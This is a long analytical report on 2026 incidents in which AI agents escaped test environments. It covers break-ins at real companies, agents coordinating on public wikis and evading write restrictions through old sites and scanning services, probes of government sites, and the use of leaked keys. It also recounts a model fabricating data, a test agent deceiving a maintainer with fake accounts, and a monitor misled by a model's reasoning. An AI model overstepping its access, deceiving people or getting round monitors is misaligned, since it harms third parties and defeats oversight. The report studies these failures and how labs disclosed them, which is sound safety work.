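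Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that it was attacking a real company, as Anthropic had reported in July, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had granted it, it always answered that nobody had. Adding a notice on the victim's system that prohibited access cut the share of reruns in which the model engaged with the site from about 69% to 23%.

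Reruns of the research model's transcript undercut Anthropic's optimism in July, which had rested partly on this model's decision to stop. Anthropic restarted the transcript from the point where the model recognised a real company, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. It might have stopped later in the others, but its restraint in the original run may have been luck. Some newer evidence suggests improvement. In simulated versions of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two later models.

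Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, and AI graders scored most of the answers. The reruns also start from transcripts that already contain a lot of bad behaviour, which may encourage more. Anthropic has released the transcript of the PyPI run, so outsiders can at least check its interpretation of that case. METR has an agreement to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks. It can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to staff about confidential matters, which is much more access than OpenAI gave its reviewers.

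The longer investigation also gave other labs information that was not in the July post. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, an AI system that reviews transcripts after a run, on the Mythos 5 case. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. This result matters to any lab that reads its agents' chains of thought to catch misbehaviour, as OpenAI now does.

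Readers had learned of an open network connection in July, and by September Anthropic had also revealed a decision about how it trained Mythos 5. It had built two versions, one of which practised on exercises designed to teach it appropriate limits, such as accepting that a task was impossible. Staff found the other version much more usable, and there were weak signs that the exercises made a model lazy, so Anthropic chose the version without them. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's misalignment.

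Anthropic also changed its description of the damage. In September, it reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted a user's account and copied users' chat histories, neither of which it had mentioned in July. But it now believed that all 15 systems that ran the PyPI package belonged to security companies that deliberately install new packages to inspect them. A day after publishing the September report, Anthropic corrected the time the package had been available from about 90 minutes to less than an hour, and the number of neighbouring systems the research model had entered from several to one.

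The July account of the open connection and the order of events has held up much better than the explanation of the models' behaviour. A lab can check a network setting in days, but Anthropic needed six weeks and a series of experiments to test its explanation. Waiting for those results would have delayed a warning that other labs could use immediately. Anthropic could have published the same facts on 30 July and left the question of alignment open.

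### Meta and Google

The technology news site The Information reported Meta's case on 5 August, and Meta confirmed it later that day. In a short statement, Meta said that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside service, and that the company had learned of this from Irregular. According to Hamit, the statement named neither the model nor the victim. The Straits Times reports that The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had altered the victim's internal environment. Meta said it was still investigating and promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts.

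Google took longer to disclose its model's break-ins. Irregular told Google about them in late July, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, but Google confirmed them only on 18 September, after questions from the *Wall Street Journal*. In a test in May, its Gemini model searched for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and guessed passwords until it got into the real company's system. In two other runs, it found other companies' login details in public repositories and used them. Google did not name the victims or the model, but said the model was not its latest.

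| | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned of the break-ins | 24 July, from its own search; a fourth in August | From Irregular, which says it told labs in late July | Late July, from Irregular |
| First public account | 30 July | 5 August | 18 September |
| What came before it | OpenAI's post | A press report the same day | A newspaper's questions |
| Detail | Long post on each incident, then a reassessment with experiments and a transcript | Short statement | Confirmation of a press report, with a short statement |
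| Stated reason | Wanted to disclose quickly and urged other labs to search | Still investigating | No harm done, so no need to publish |

Google claimed that the break-ins did no harm, and *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information from the companies. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google did not consider this misalignment because the model stopped each time it realised it was in a real system. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion from its research model in July, but its own reruns later weakened that conclusion. Gemini stopped in all three cases, which is better evidence than a single case, but Google's confirmation did not include transcripts or experiments that would let others judge how reliably the model stops.

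By September, Google's account was of limited use for fixing the fault. Anthropic had described the open connection seven weeks earlier, and Sabin reports that Irregular said it had resolved all known issues weeks before. A fuller account could still have been valuable, because Google's transcripts would have allowed a comparison with Claude. Four developers' models had gone through the same faulty environment, which is as close to a natural experiment as outsiders are likely to get.

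The lack of detail also leaves the number of victims uncertain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each described a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Opus 4.7 found user accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com" in the real company's system, and Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left them. Claude's parallel runs may have created them, but another lab's model could have too. None of the labs has named the real company it described, so outsiders can't tell whether the three labs' models attacked the same company or different ones.

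### Did disclosure cause these discoveries?

OpenAI's post almost certainly led Anthropic to find its own containment failures. Anthropic credits the post with prompting its review, and it began searching two days after the post appeared. It had little reason to invent this explanation, which amounts to admitting that it had not been looking before. The January incident had by then gone unnoticed for about six months, which suggests that Anthropic's normal checks would not have found it soon.

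The evidence for Meta and Google is less direct. Both learned of their cases from Irregular, and neither has described finding its case through its own search. Gulf News points out that Irregular informed Google after the reports about Hugging Face, but that order of events doesn't establish a cause. Anthropic's July post provides better evidence, because it says Irregular had not known about the open connection until Anthropic detected it. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular says it notified the relevant labs in late July. The most likely sequence is that OpenAI's post led Anthropic to search, Anthropic privately alerted Irregular, and Irregular then alerted its other clients. The last step is an inference, because Irregular may also have begun to check its records after reading OpenAI's post.

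If that sequence is right, publication was essential only at the start. OpenAI had no particular reason to write to Anthropic, because the flaw its agents had exploited was in OpenAI's own systems, so only a public account could reach a lab that did not know it had a problem. Irregular knew who its clients were and could tell them in private. Meta and Google would therefore probably have learned of their break-ins even if Anthropic had never published. The public would probably have found out later, if at all, since both companies confirmed their cases only when journalists already had the story.

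Another tester, METR (2026), reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. Anthropic's first scan missed a break-in, which is a reason to wait for that update.

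## What became public only because outsiders found it?

Meta and Google already knew about their models' break-ins when reporters asked. In September 2026, researchers and volunteers with no access to any lab's records also began finding AI agents' activity by searching old wikis, public logs and web archives. Most of what they found was less serious than a break-in, but much of it was months old and no lab had mentioned it.

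A lab may say nothing about an incident because it doesn't know about it, doesn't think it's worth reporting, or knows and is waiting to disclose it. Better monitoring would help only in the first case.

### The wiki incident

After the Hugging Face break-in, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen looked for other AI agents on the open internet. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, explains how they narrowed the search. A lab may let an agent read web pages but not post anything. Some very old websites, however, accept changes through the kind of request that normally only fetches a page, so an agent with read-only access could still write to them. The researchers asked Kimi K3, an openly available Chinese model, which kinds of software had this weakness, and its list included early wikis.

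TechSpot reports that the researchers uncovered the activity in late August. It was on DSEwiki, a 25-year-old German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the past decade. The researchers published their findings on 4 September in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*.

The wiki's administrator had deleted many of the agents' pages, but the site keeps a history of every edit longer than 64 characters, and the researchers used it to rebuild the deleted text. Other sites in the study kept less, so a few pages are permanently lost. The researchers removed personal information and ordinary human traffic, then put the rest online for anyone to download.

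News reports gave different totals for the posts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) explains why. The researchers counted about 18,000 posts by agents across all the sites they examined, with roughly 17,000 on DSEwiki and the rest on sites such as PublicTestWiki and Uncyclopedia. The agents posted under more than 3,700 names, but that isn't a count of agents, because one agent could use several names.

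The agents had a time limit for tasks that required several rounds of online searches. From 24 May they posted lists of useful links on DSEwiki. Activity jumped on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the following week. They asked one another for answers, pooled their results and shared ways round their restrictions. Some tried to predict which questions would come next, and some impersonated the site's moderators, as collusion.wiki describes. The agents were allowed to be online, but as far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had blocked them from writing to the internet, which makes this a containment failure.

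Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports that at the peak the wiki's administrator was deleting around 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. When the agents noticed that the deletions ran in alphabetical order, they began making backup pages with names that started with "ZZZ". They also replaced the wiki's front page with their own links nine times, and the administrator restored it each time.

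On 4 September readers had good but incomplete evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose such a name. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that anyone can rent. The strongest clue was that on 21 June visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the site the way a person would, and the editing stopped the next day. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that the agents were its own.

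The researchers could read what the agents had posted but not their chains of thought. They couldn't tell whether the task was part of training or a test, and they called their account of events a best guess. They thought these agents were probably a separate group from the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

### When did OpenAI know about the wiki?

OpenAI published nothing about the wiki before 4 September. In early August, after a report that the company had found other containment failures, a spokesperson referred Reuters to an earlier statement that OpenAI was reviewing "broader activity from our models", according to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*.

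On 4 September Reuters reported the researchers' findings, along with claims from unnamed people familiar with the matter. In the passages Willison quotes, two of these people said OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. Four said people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation.

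OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation, and said it couldn't respond to the findings because Reuters and the researchers had refused to share them before publication. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* pointed out that, if Reuters' sources were right, OpenAI already knew about the incident and lacked only the text of the report. The denial didn't address whether officials had known about the incident.

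A day later OpenAI acknowledged in a post on X that it had not disclosed what it now called the "wiki incident". It said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question to discuss in publications, whereas it had handled the Hugging Face break-in through its normal process for security incidents. It promised a framework for reporting misalignment, which followed on 16 September. Gizmodo asked OpenAI whether the post meant it had known about the wiki before Reuters sought comment, but had received no reply when it published its article.

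Someone at OpenAI probably did know on 21 June, because people on its network had visited the obscure German wiki the day before. The end of a training run could explain why the editing stopped, but not those visits. Senior officials may still have learned of the editing only in the summer, since the news could have failed to reach them, as it did with the agents' other message board. On-call staff found that board on the Artifactory server six days after the wiki visits, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't hear about it.

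OpenAI may therefore have stayed silent in June and July because its senior officials didn't know, but that probably doesn't explain its silence in late August. If officials had known for weeks by 4 September, they probably knew on 26 August, when OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in. That report described agents leaving one another messages on an internal server, and OpenAI could have added that other agents had been doing the same on a public website. This conclusion depends on Reuters' unnamed sources, since OpenAI hasn't said when its officials found out.

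OpenAI says it didn't disclose the incident publicly because it didn't seem to require that. This is plausible because the agents had not broken into the wiki or stolen anything from it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* found that the case also fitted poorly into the reporting categories of the European code of practice that OpenAI has signed. But OpenAI did send the European Commission an incident report about the wiki. The Commission confirmed this on 7 September but wouldn't say when the report had arrived.

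That date would help decide between the explanations. If OpenAI filed the report before 4 September, it considered the incident serious enough to report to a regulator but not to the public. If it filed afterwards, it may only have been reacting to the publicity.

After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of any similar cases. Nolan reports that, according to Ryan, the company refused to answer. Even if OpenAI had classified the wiki as research, by then it had reason to know that lawmakers were interested in such cases.

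OpenAI couldn't have counted on keeping the incident secret, because the evidence was publicly available on dozens of websites. Willison thought a cover-up would therefore have made no sense, but the posts had been on a public site since May and outsiders didn't find them until late August. On the evidence so far, OpenAI knew and waited for at least part of the summer. We don't yet know whether it was deliberately hiding the incident or hadn't decided what to call it.

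### More websites, less certainty

The report of 4 September encouraged other people to search. Some organised on a Discord server called Swarmchasers, and by 10 September they claimed to have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). On the same day, Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) counted more than 10 previously undisclosed sites, based on six independent investigations and data Reuters had reviewed. Reuters judged that the behaviour did not amount to hacking.

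Outsiders found that agents had made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, and had traded more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, also reports that a researcher, Kenneth DeGraff, found that agents had collected access keys people had carelessly left online and used them to get data from a crime statistics site run by the FBI. The data was public and almost anyone can apply for a key, so the researchers stressed that the agents had not hacked a private FBI database.

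DeGraff found some of this activity on a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University. Agents had requested one campus news address tens of thousands of times, and their requests left crime-data queries and one person's access key in a log that anyone could read. The university had little reason to look for AI agents there, and the key's owner had no way of knowing it was public.

OpenAI itself has reported a similar case. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe how, on 15 May, one of its internal models searched GitHub for leaked keys while looking for data on earnings in US counties. It logged in with one but still failed to get the data. It then gave nine values and claimed to have copied them from a chart. An outsider might have noticed that the model used the key, but only OpenAI could have discovered that it had made up its answer.

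Attribution is weaker for these sites than for DSEwiki. Axios reported on 10 September that independent researchers had not confirmed many of the finds, that volunteers had not yet traced most of the new sites to any company, and that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. An agent's messages may show what task it was working on, but they don't usually identify its operator. Outsiders can't yet say whether OpenAI stayed silent about these sites, because some of the agents may have belonged to someone else.

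### Transluce's search through public web scans

On 23 September, Transluce, an independent AI research lab, published *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). Urlquery.net is a free security service that visits a web address for a user and reports what it finds. Agents had discovered that they could use it to fetch pages they couldn't fetch themselves. Many of the service's scans are public, including scans the agents requested, and the researchers collected about 30,000 that may have come from agents.

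In three cases, agents that failed to get some data began testing the site that held it for security flaws:

- **University of New Mexico, 25–26 May.** The agents wanted a photograph from the university's digital library. After ordinary requests failed, they sent seven probes.
- **Data USA, 28 May.** This is a public portal for US government data. The agents were looking for education figures, and after a badly formed query returned errors, they sent 12 probes.
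- **Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, 20–21 June.** The agents wanted data on medicines. When the institute's firewall blocked the download, they tried one exploit and then fetched the same file from a server that the institute used for testing.

The researchers found no sign that any of the probes worked, and the Australian file was public anyway. These cases matter more because the agents' tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity, as the researchers say in Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026). The agents in Transluce's study were looking up statistics and a photograph. At Hugging Face and in Irregular's tests, the agents had been working on hacking exercises, so from those incidents alone a lab might have concluded that only such exercises needed especially secure sandboxes.

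The study also found an earlier case than any previously reported. The earliest had been at RubyGems, a public registry for Ruby software, where agents were active from 5 May. Transluce found a clear case from 6 March, when an agent was trying to get statistics on drug enforcement in Thailand. It first requested the data directly, then tried a service that converts web pages to text, and finally packed a small program into a web address for the scanner to open. Thousands of requests using the same technique followed from mid-April.

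Cable and colleagues link the Data USA and Australian cases to the DSEwiki agents, which OpenAI has confirmed were its own, because the targets, tactics and timing match. The requests that began in mid-April sought many of the same sources as the wiki agents and collapsed on the same day as the wiki activity. That timing is strong evidence, since two unrelated companies would be unlikely to stop their agents on the same day. Cable and colleagues don't link the New Mexico case to the DSEwiki agents.

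The evidence for the March case is weaker because its main link to the later requests is the technique, which a different lab's agent could also have come up with. Transluce also found bursts of simpler requests from November 2025, for theme park data and Thai government statistics, but is less confident that these came from the same agents. The researchers suggest that the agents may have learned the behaviour over several training runs, but say their evidence doesn't prove this.

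The public scans can't show everything the agents did. On 14 June agents created a disposable email address and used it to try to register an account with the scanning service. Account holders can make their scans private, so the researchers couldn't rule out successful attacks that they couldn't see.

A week later Transluce extended the search to Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that can also fetch pages on request. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described two more failed hacking attempts, on a US Department of Education data site and on Library and Archives Canada. The researchers also found agents using aggressive methods short of hacking on the websites of the White House, several federal departments and agencies in five states. They found no case in which agents obtained nonpublic information.

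The security firm Asymmetric Security was less reassuring after its own 48-hour check of public data. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) found that agents had got into staging environments, the servers where an organisation tests changes before they go live. Some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible. The firm concluded that public information alone was not enough to rule out access to sensitive data. This is compatible with Transluce's result, which covered only what its datasets contained, because such datasets might miss some of the agents' activity.

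Nobody outside OpenAI can tell when the company learned of the three probing episodes, but it could have found a lead early. Asymmetric reproduces a DSEwiki page from 21 June on which an agent asked others for Australian medicines data and ways to retrieve it. OpenAI's visitors began browsing the wiki the same day. Anyone who read that page would have learned which Australian institute the agents were interested in, but there is no evidence that the visitors read it.

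### The Medicare portal

The Medicare intrusion of 18 June, the most serious of the Australian cases, wasn't in Transluce's study. It happened two days before the agents turned to the health institute, and the Australian government revealed it on 23 September, the day Transluce published.

The portal holds statistics on Medicare and medicines, according to the government's description in Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*. Officials stressed that it contains no individual medical information and that the underlying Medicare systems were not compromised. The agent was in training at the time.

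The intrusion happened during the wiki's busiest week, and agents on the wiki were also looking for Australian medicines data. These similarities suggest a connection between the Medicare agent and the other agents, but they do not prove that it was using the wiki. Transluce wrote only that the incidents the prime minister announced probably overlapped with its own findings.

OpenAI says it discovered the intrusion in August. If so, it was unaware of the intrusion for at least six weeks, which is a failure of monitoring rather than disclosure. It told the Australian government on 10 September, which would be 10 to 40 days after an August discovery. OpenAI may have spent some of that time working out what the agent had done and which agency to contact. By comparison, Anthropic began contacting victims three days after it identified its first incidents.

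In its 5 September statement about the wiki, OpenAI said it was still notifying parties its models had affected in less significant ways. It told the Australian government five days later. If OpenAI counted the Medicare portal among these less significant cases, that ranking may explain part of the delay. OpenAI may also have notified the government sooner because outsiders had just published thousands of wiki posts, including some about Australian health data. The order of events fits that explanation but doesn't establish it.

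The case also shows a limit of searching from outside. Researchers found the wiki because it stores old edits, and they found the probes because a scanning service publishes its reports. The Medicare intrusion was more serious than either, but an attack on a government server may leave nothing in a public archive. Without the notice of 10 September, Australian officials might never have known to look.

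### How long each disclosure took

The long delays have different causes. In Anthropic's first three cases, nearly all of the delay came before anyone noticed the break-ins, and the company published six days after identifying them. Google knew of its cases for about seven weeks before it confirmed them. With the wiki, most of the delay came after OpenAI's apparent visit on 21 June. These comparisons rely mainly on dates from the labs, because outsiders can seldom check when a company first learned of a case.

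The two quickest disclosures with known dates came from a victim and a government body. Hugging Face published on 16 July, seven days after the agents' earliest known activity in the attack. Lemieux and Abouzeid date AISI's test to 25–28 July and its public report to 4 August.

The last column of the table shows the time from the first known event to the first public account, whoever gave it. A dash marks a date missing from the accounts discussed so far.

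| Case | Event (2026) | Detection | Victim told | Public told | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 9–13 July | By Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI identified its models on 20 July | Found the break-in itself | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI | 7 days |
| AISI test | 25–28 July | — | GitHub, before the public | 4 August, by AISI | 10 days |
| Anthropic: first three cases | From April | 24 July | From 27 July; two of three reached | 30 July, by Anthropic | 13–17 weeks |
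| Anthropic: fourth case | January | August | — | 9 September, by Anthropic | 31–36 weeks |
| OpenAI: test built by Irregular | — | — | — | 4 August, by OpenAI | — |
| Meta | — | Probably late July, from Irregular | — | 5 August, by the press, then Meta | — |
| Google | May | Late July, from Irregular | Yes; date — | 18 September, by Google after press questions | 16–20 weeks |
| OpenAI: DSEwiki | From 24 May | Probably 21 June | — | 4 September, by researchers | 15 weeks |
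| Probes of three data providers, two tied to OpenAI | 25 May–21 June | — | — | 23 September, by Transluce | 17 weeks |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | 23 September, by the Australian government | 14 weeks |

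## What can be inferred from the incidents that are published?

All ten cases in the table above became public between 16 July and 23 September 2026, although the earliest dated from January. OpenAI ran at least some of the agents in five of them, Anthropic in two, and Meta and Google in one each. Many of the cases surfaced when they did because labs and volunteers had started looking, so the dates don't show that containment failures became common over the summer. Nor do the counts show that OpenAI is the least safe of the four labs, because a lab's total depends on how many runs it carries out, how closely it watches them and how much it discloses.

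### What a single case can establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a behaviour is possible. In the UK AI Security Institute's July test, an agent invented several people and used them to press a real programmer into accepting malicious code. AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone, because until then it was not clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. The incident showed that such models can need it, and would have shown this even if nothing had gone wrong in any other run.

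A case can also identify a control that failed. Hugging Face's security software combined the first signs of the July intrusion into a coherent picture of an attack, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid, but it rated the alert too low to page the on-call team. Any company can check its own alert settings for the same fault. AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, a general security system flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff were reading the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour. Other testers now know to look for Tor traffic as an early sign.

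It is harder to tell which failure mattered most. At the time of the Hugging Face attack, no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning, the agents could get out through OpenAI's package server, and Hugging Face's alert reached nobody. Closing one of these gaps might have prevented the break-in, or the agents might have found another route. To find out, researchers need cases in which a control worked. Lemieux and Abouzeid collected no such cases, so they don't claim that any condition they identify is necessary or sufficient for an incident.

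AISI could infer a little more because it reviewed all its runs, including the uneventful ones. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompts may have contributed to the incidents, but they can't be the whole cause, because some agents with correct instructions also went outside the exercise.

### Why a count of incidents misleads

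The number of incidents that the public hears about is, on average, the product of four quantities:

published incidents = runs × true rate × share monitored × chance of publication

The true rate is the number of incidents per run. The share monitored is the share of runs that a lab checks well enough to notice an incident, and the chance of publication is the chance that an incident it has noticed becomes public. Take two invented labs that each carry out a million runs:

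| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Incidents that happen | 20 | 60 |
| Share of runs monitored | 80% | 20% |
| Incidents the lab notices | 16 | 12 |
| Chance of publication | 75% | 50% |
| Incidents the public hears about | 12 | 6 |

Lab B had three times as many incidents as Lab A but appears to have had half as many. A reader who knew the two percentages could divide Lab B's 6 published incidents by 0.2 and then by 0.5 to get 60. Without the percentages, the reader knows only that Lab B had at least 6.

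Changes in a lab's published count over time can mislead in the same way. Suppose Lab B halves its incidents to 30 and also adopts Lab A's monitoring and openness. The public would then hear about 18 incidents instead of 6, so the published count would triple even though the lab had become safer.

The formula holds only if incidents are as common in the runs a lab doesn't check as in the runs it checks. A lab that checks its riskiest runs first will find a larger share of its incidents than the share of runs it checks. The formula also leaves out incidents that outsiders find, such as the one on the German wiki. With numbers as small as 12 and 6, chance could change the totals by several incidents.

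Two papers on AI incidents in general, which share some authors, reach much the same conclusion. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argue that a raw count combines three things: how often a system does harm per use, how much people use it, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. The formula above divides the last of these into monitoring and publication, because better software can fix poor monitoring but labs decide whether to publish.

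Outsiders rarely know either percentage for a real lab. One of the few available figures comes from OpenAI, whose monitors covered 20% of the samples in the training runs behind two misalignment incidents it reported. In one, models left themselves instructions to conceal their mistakes, and the monitor caught this six weeks later.

### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's July test comes closest to supplying the inputs for the formula, because AISI published the number of runs and reviewed all of them. To compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for hacking exercises, AISI tested seven models on them between 25 and 28 July. The models had open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers.

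Nineteen unsanctioned actions were found in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them across nine runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

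The actions varied considerably in seriousness. In the worst sequence, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project, used fake accounts to vouch for it and, when challenged, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only inside an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that several cases came close to causing it and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

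GPT-5.6 Sol's run had no such human target. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model opened accounts with six internet services, got past four anti-bot checks, and set up a server on the public internet to attack the exercise's target. Four Mythos 5 runs also exposed attack tools to the internet. The count of 19 therefore includes both attempts to deceive real people and attacks on the intended target that exposed servers or tools to the public internet.

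Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4.5% to 14.4%. They were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate on the same challenge, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent. Both the rate and the gap between the two models are therefore more uncertain than they would be with independent runs.

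The overall figure also depends on how many times AISI tested each model. If it had tested all seven equally often, and each had behaved as it did in July, the share would have been about 3.4%. The five other models did nothing of the kind in their 44 combined runs, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%.

These percentages come from agents that were trying to break into something, with an open connection and without the filters that protect the public versions. Nobody had told them to avoid real people, and some had prompts that wrongly ruled out a legitimate solution. All of those conditions are different when a customer asks a released model to tidy a spreadsheet. The rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, but AISI's test can't show how much lower. No one can assume it is zero, since Transluce found agents probing websites for weaknesses while they were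 only looking up statistics.

### Two rates for two questions

Anthropic's July search produced the only other published figure of this kind. Six of the 141,006 runs it covered, or about 4 in every 100,000, ended in a break-in. AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times higher. That gap can't reflect a difference between labs, because nine of AISI's ten runs involved an Anthropic model.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend a template in which analysts specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts and over what period, before they start counting. Applying it shows how the AISI and Anthropic figures differ. For AISI, the question is how many runs of two hacking exercises over four days in July, with internet access and no classifiers, included an unsanctioned action on the live internet. For Anthropic, it is how many hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access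 ended with Claude inside somebody else's system. Anthropic's event is much narrower and its pool of runs much larger, and many of those runs may never have had a working connection.

Anthropic's figure is a lower bound. If only some of the 141,006 runs had an open connection, the rate among those was higher. The search also missed the January break-in, which brings the total to seven runs. Dividing those seven by the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search would give about 1.5 per 100 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the first figure. Most of that drop would come from adding transcripts in which a break-in was never likely, so a lab could make its rate look reassuring by including many such transcripts.

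Mengesha and colleagues advise analysts to give no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. By that standard, nobody can yet state a general rate of containment failure for AI agents.

### Who acted, and why

Lemieux and Abouzeid, two criminologists at Georgetown University, built what they call an evidence profile for the incidents of 2026. They rated each one on four points: the setting in which it happened, how independent the source was, how confident a reader can be that an AI agent acted, and how confident a reader can be about why. They allowed a high rating for the explanation only where somebody had run a controlled comparison or confirmed it independently. These are some of their ratings:

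| Incident | That an agent acted | Why it acted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | High | Medium, contested | OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators |
| Anthropic's four break-ins | High | Medium, revised | Anthropic |
| AISI's test | High | Medium | AISI |
| OpenAI model that used a leaked key and made up data | High | Low | OpenAI |
| Pricing agents that drifted towards high prices | High | High | Academic experiments |
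| Blog post attacking a software maintainer | Low | Low | The maintainer |

The full profile has 16 rows. Thirteen have a high rating for who acted, but only the pricing experiments have a high rating for why. The experimenters could change one condition at a time and watch the result, which nobody can do with an accident. In the last row, even who acted is uncertain, because an anonymous person was operating the agent that published the post.

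Separate ratings for what happened and why it happened prevent the common mistake of treating solid evidence about events as support for a guess about motives. Between July and September, for example, Anthropic withdrew its explanation but did not change its account of which models had broken in. The ratings also justify different responses. A lab that knows its agent broke in can warn the victim and close the connection without knowing why, but retraining the model based on a wrong explanation could leave the fault in place.

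Lemieux and Abouzeid based the ratings on their own judgement, although each coded the incidents separately before they compared results. A bigger weakness is that they excluded incidents known only through press coverage, which is presumably why no row covers the break-ins by Meta's and Google's models. Eight rows concern OpenAI alone. Ranking the labs by this profile would penalise those that published enough to be included.

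### Putting every model through the same test

The explanation for AISI's own incident was still unsettled in August. Willison quotes AISI's technical report as saying it was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. In reasoning that iTnews reproduces, the agent judged that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but it seems to have concluded that the programmers it targeted were part of the exercise.

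On 23 October AISI (2026) announced the results of a follow-up investigation, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). A long task overflows a model's working memory, so the software periodically replaces the record of the task with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

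With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With 16 added facts, it still attacked in every trial. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 trials (12%). They point out that a real instruction like this would normally come in the prompt, not in a summary, so 12% is not the rate at which the model ignores its users. But the result weakens the theory that Mythos 5 attacked because it didn't know the attack was wrong.

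The investigation also allows a fairer comparison between models than any count of accidents. The researchers put seven models through the same situation. Six of them, including models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently attacked even though they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios, ran eight models through them, and found that other models made the same kind of attack as Mythos 5.

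In a test like this, the number of runs is known and the researchers check all of them, so monitoring and publication no longer distort the comparison. But a model may recognise that it is being tested. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the first experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for the result to mean much. They also think Opus 5.5 may have behaved better partly because it suspected an alignment test. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could look safest in the laboratory and still cause accidents elsewhere.

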